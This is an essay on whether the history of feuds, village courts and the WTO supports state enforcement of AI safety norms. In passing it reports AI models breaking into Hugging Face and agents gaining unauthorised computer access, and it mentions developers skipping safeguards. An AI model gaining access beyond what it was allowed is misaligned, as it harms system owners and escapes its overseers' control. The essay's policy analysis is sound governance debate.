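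Their best evidence that feuds were orderly is how long these systems lasted. A war of all against all could hardly have produced Iceland's appeal court or the registers in which German cities filed letters declaring feuds. The main weakness of the argument is that an orderly feud could still be terrible for people outside it. The historian Gadi Algazi pointed out that German lords fought each other largely by plundering each other's peasants, who then needed a lord's protection all the more. A feud could therefore follow every rule and still destroy villages while leaving the nobles' power intact.

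Skeletons offer a little support for Hobbes's claim that a central power reduces violence. Archaeologists found weapon injuries on 72% of the Viking Age men they examined from Norway, where local clans held most of the power. Violence was less common in Denmark, which was more centralised. However, the comparison covers only two countries and a limited number of graves, and the countries also differed in other ways.

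Homicide rates also leave out the violence that states commit, such as executions and the wars into which kings led their newly obedient nobles. An estimate of whether consolidation saved lives overall would have to include deaths from both, but for most of these centuries the records of them are no better than those of murders.

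## Whether the history of feuds and courts carries over to AI

The history of feuds suggests an argument for letting the state enforce AI safety norms:

1. People who enforce their own claims judge in their own cause and provoke retaliation.
2. When states took over enforcement, they reduced this harm.
3. AI developers stand to one another roughly as feuding families did.
4. The state should therefore enforce AI safety norms.

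John Locke made the first point of this argument in 1689, when he wrote that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends, and that anger leads them to punish others too harshly. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the second in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which largely credits states for a long fall in violence. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) comes close to the conclusion by arguing that humanity might survive some future technologies only with much stronger policing and global governance.

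Bostrom reasons from how dangerous the technologies could be, not from feuds. Belfield takes his model from nuclear controls, while Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, take theirs from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. The third step and the argument as a whole are a reconstruction, so these authors aren't responsible if it fails.

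### Ranchers and merchants

Private enforcement does not always lead to feuds. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied how neighbours in Shasta County, in rural northern California, dealt with stray cattle. In some parts of the county the law made a cattle owner pay for any damage, and in others the victim usually had to bear it. Residents mostly ignored this difference and expected owners throughout the county to control their animals. They kept a rough mental account of damage and favours. If a neighbour ran up too large a debt, others would gossip about him, then warn him, and eventually perhaps kill his bull.

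Hardly anyone sued. *Of Coase and Cattle* attributes this to high transaction costs, meaning that using the law took more time and money than most disputes were worth. These people judged their own disputes and sometimes used force, but they seldom set off a cycle of revenge. The stakes were small, and they would need each other's help again.

The state may also have mattered more than the neighbours admitted. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book on the county, notes that he acknowledges in places that law affects informal order. Someone who shot a neighbour's bull presumably knew that a sheriff would come if the neighbour shot back. Karsten objects instead, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, that Ellickson relies too much on the economist's picture of people as rational calculators.

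The more important limit for AI is that, as Ellickson went on to argue, close-knit groups develop norms that serve their own members. One of his examples was 19th-century whalers, who had workable rules about who owned a harpooned whale but no rule limiting how many whales they killed. Frontier developers could similarly develop norms that protect one another, such as not poaching staff in the middle of a project, without protecting the public.

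Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) modelled how medieval merchants avoided judging their own cases at the fairs of Champagne, in northern France, where traders from distant cities met. In their model, a private judge kept track of who had cheated and failed to pay compensation. Merchants asked the judge about strangers before dealing with them, so a cheat soon had no one to trade with, and the judge needed no soldiers to enforce rulings. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie replied in 2012 that the real fairs depended heavily on public officials, because the counts of Champagne ran courts there and enforced the courts' decisions.

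Societies also vary in whether third parties punish offenders. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes a study of 444 offences among the Mentawai of Indonesia that found no evidence of third-party punishment. Victims demanded redress themselves, and third parties often mediated. The first premise is therefore too broad. Private enforcement is most dangerous when the stakes are high, the parties don't need each other and nobody neutral is available to judge.

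### Who gained when rulers took over

The second premise is already in some doubt, because the homicide records are too poor to show how much safer courts made people. Survivorship bias is a further problem, because the states historians know best are the ones that lasted. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Many rulers of the units that disappeared had also tried to control violence. Someone in 1500 deciding whether to hand a claim over to the local prince could not know whether that prince's state would last.

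Rulers profited from taking over justice. The English crown kept convicted killers' goods, and the Norwegian king collected tax from the Icelanders who accepted his law. Tilly compared early states to protection rackets, which charge people for safety from a danger the racketeer partly creates. Subjects may still have gained from the courts, but because rulers had money to gain, the fact that they took over justice is weak evidence that doing so was good for anyone else.

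Peace at home did not always extend to foreigners either. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* draws the conclusion in its title from a comparison of many cultures. It also describes how ancient Egyptian rulers justified offensive war and the slaughter of defeated enemies as law enforcement.

A government that polices AI developers will also have its own interests. In the Anthropic dispute, the department that declared the company a security risk was also its customer.

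### Guns and village courts in Enga

In Enga, a highland province of Papua New Guinea, clans fought wars over land, theft and insults. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) describes how, from about 1850, they made peace by paying compensation, mostly in pigs. Australian administrators suppressed the fighting from the 1950s, but it returned shortly before independence in 1975.

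Clans fought with bows and arrows until 1990, when young men began using shotguns and semi-automatic rifles. Elders who had negotiated settlements lost control of the young men. Between 1991 and 2010, about 500 wars killed 4,816 people in a population of 400,000 to 500,000. War alone therefore killed between 48 and 60 people per 100,000 a year, compared with Eisner's average of 32 for all homicides in 13th- and 14th-century Europe.

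| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

Wiessner and Pupu (2012), in *Toward peace*, studied 501 of these wars and 129 customary court sessions. They report that people turned to elder leaders, who adapted customary institutions to restore peace. The national government had authorised village courts, where local magistrates applied custom. These courts ordinarily deal with minor wrongs such as theft and assault, but from 1982 a special branch arbitrated wars. Magistrates aimed for compensation more than punishment. According to Pacific Standard's *The Wars That Really Ended All Wars*, clans had to pay for what their own fighters did, and they ostracised men for whom they repeatedly had to pay.

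The state's courts were far less useful. Only 10% of cases in the district courts ended in a fine or jail. Witnesses failed to appear, or the parties took the dispute to the customary court, where 98% of cases produced a compensation order, a settlement or an agreement to negotiate. These figures somewhat exaggerate the customary courts' advantage, since agreeing to negotiate is much easier than proving a crime. The University of Utah also quotes Wiessner on two other causes of the peace, economic exhaustion and Christianity. No similar province went without the customary courts, so nobody can say how much of the decline they caused.

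Wiessner and Pupu warned that the peace might not last, and it didn't. In February 2024 an ambush killed 49 people according to police figures reported by TIME, or an estimated 60 to 70 according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *Papua New Guinea*. The government and tribal leaders negotiated a ceasefire that March, but fighting in the same district killed another 31 people in 2025. Devpolicy Blog's *Enga tribal violence* (2024) reports that Papua New Guinea has about 50,000 illegal firearms and one police officer for every 1,845 people, while the UN recommends one for every 450.

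In Enga, customary courts helped to control a kind of violence that the state could not, but they had the state's permission and could not keep the peace indefinitely. The case therefore supports neither side's simple version of history. In *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace*, Kipongi, Forsyth and Dinnen (2025) propose paying respected local people to monitor each settlement, with quick support from the police or army when the monitors ask for it. They also propose that local leaders promise not to fund fighting and lose money if they break the promise.

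The arrival of guns is the closest parallel to AI. An informal system that had worked with weaker weapons broke down when guns arrived. People took about 15 years to adapt it, and thousands died in that time. Safety norms that developers worked out for weaker models could fail just as quickly when more powerful models arrive.

### Developers punish too little

Feuding families were quick to punish each other, but AI developers rarely are. They delay their own models and refuse some customers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no rival attacked OpenAI in response. A pivotal act would be an attack on rivals, but so far it is only an idea. The cycle of revenge that courts were supposed to end therefore barely exists among developers, and the third premise fails as stated.

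AI developers have the opposite problem of too little punishment. In the two-developer example, each company gained 4 by skipping safeguards and nobody punished it. A king who took over from feuding families replaced one set of punishments with another, whereas a state that starts enforcing AI safety norms mostly adds penalties where there were none. Feuding societies benefited from less revenge, so we can learn little from them about what state enforcement would achieve for AI.

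The victims of an AI-assisted attack also differ from those of a feud. After a killing, the dead man's relatives usually knew whom to blame and had a duty to act. Victims of an AI-assisted attack have no relatives with that duty, and may not know whose model to blame. They are more like the German peasants whose villages burned while two lords settled a quarrel. This comparison supports state enforcement more than the one with feuding families does, because the peasants could not enforce anything themselves.

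Societies could also survive many feuds while they worked out how to stop them, but they might not get a second chance after an AI catastrophe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that weak enforcement leaves a 1% chance each year of an irreversible disaster. Japan's new government took five years to ban revenge killing, and the chance of disaster over that period would be about 5%. The Holy Roman Empire took 392 years to get from its first temporary peace to a permanent ban, which would raise the chance to about 98%. Anyone who takes this risk seriously cannot wait for good institutions to evolve, but a government that hurries is more likely to build a bad one.

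One part of the comparison carries over, because developers also judge their own cases. OpenAI decided what its framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic decided when its promise to pause should end. Locke's point about self-love applies at least as well to a company with billions of dollars at stake as to an angry relative in a feud, although it makes the company too lenient with itself rather than too harsh with others.

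### The rise and fall of the trade court

Governments used to enforce trade agreements much as families enforced claims. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, a panel could rule on a complaint, but the ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. The United States often judged its own disputes, using a 1974 law that allowed it to penalise countries whose trade practices it considered unfair.

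The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this system in 1995. Its members promised not to decide for themselves that another member had broken the rules. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, opposed it. The loser could appeal to a permanent Appellate Body with seven members. If the loser refused to comply, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate, and arbitrators set the amount.

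In a 1999 dispute over bananas, the WTO licensed retaliation and limited it, as officials in Tokugawa Japan did when they registered avengers. The United States claimed that European import rules were costing it $520 million a year, and the arbitrators allowed it to retaliate for $191.4 million.

American governments of both parties came to believe the Appellate Body was going beyond the agreed rules. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the body cannot hear the appeal. The United States did this after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute, but it binds only the countries that join. In April 2025 the United States and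 China took turns raising tariffs on each other until the American rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%.

Iceland's courts lasted more than 300 years without an executive, while the WTO's appeal system lasted 24 years. Consolidation can therefore be reversed, and it is especially fragile among countries because no higher government can force a powerful member to stay.

### AI rules that stop at the border

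AI laws have the same weakness. California can fine a developer that does business there and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but neither can stop a company elsewhere from training a dangerous model and putting its weights online. Trager and colleagues expect country-by-country regulation to be inadequate in some places and disjointed in others.

"International Governance of Civilian AI" proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Governments usually struggle to agree on punishing a violator, but with that requirement, the bans would apply automatically unless governments jointly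 agreed not to impose them. Belfield similarly proposes selling advanced chips only to countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI.

Exclusion of this kind resembles Icelandic outlawry, since the community judges together and each member enforces the judgment itself. It would probably work well against a small country that needs foreign chips and customers, but much less well against the United States or China, which have leading developers and enormous markets of their own. Either could answer an import ban with tariffs, and the WTO might never give a final ruling because its Appellate Body no longer functions.

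The two governments have started far more modestly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while China's State Council calls them a dialogue on AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the agreement left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to share.

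Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

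Experts disagree about what the channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests an alert whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning, but it would require each government to tell its main rival about embarrassing failures that hurt nobody.

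Triolo adds that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The US government couldn't warn China about an escape it didn't know about. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach even to California.

At best, the channel would help with detection. Neither government has agreed to let anyone else judge whether its companies broke a norm, or to accept a penalty. The channel has about as much force as the three days' notice Frederick Barbarossa required before a feud, although notice can prevent a panicked response to an accident. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

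### What is left of the argument

Supporters of state enforcement have a good case even without the comparison to feuding families. A developer has a large financial stake in finding its own model safe, and the people it might harm have no part in the decision. Supporters can also argue that developers may have left each other alone only because none yet has the power to stop the rest. If that changes, the feud comparison would fit much better, and it would be late to start setting up state enforcement.

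Defenders of the developers can reply that the state isn't neutral either. It buys AI for its armed forces and wants to stay ahead of its rivals. In September President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A developer reasons the same way when it skips safeguards because its competitor might. If the United States and China each took full control of their own companies, two heavily armed governments would replace a handful of firms as judges in their own cause.

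This reply is strong between countries but weaker within one. A developer can take its own government to court, as Anthropic did, winning one of its two cases. A member of the public harmed by a developer's private decision to release a model usually has much less protection, and often doesn't know there was a decision to challenge.

History therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the argument's original one. A developer should not have the final say on whether it has broken a safety norm, and whoever does needs the backing of an authority that can make the developer stop. The judge could be a court, a regulator or a state-authorised private body, as long as it is independent of the developer and of any government department buying the model.
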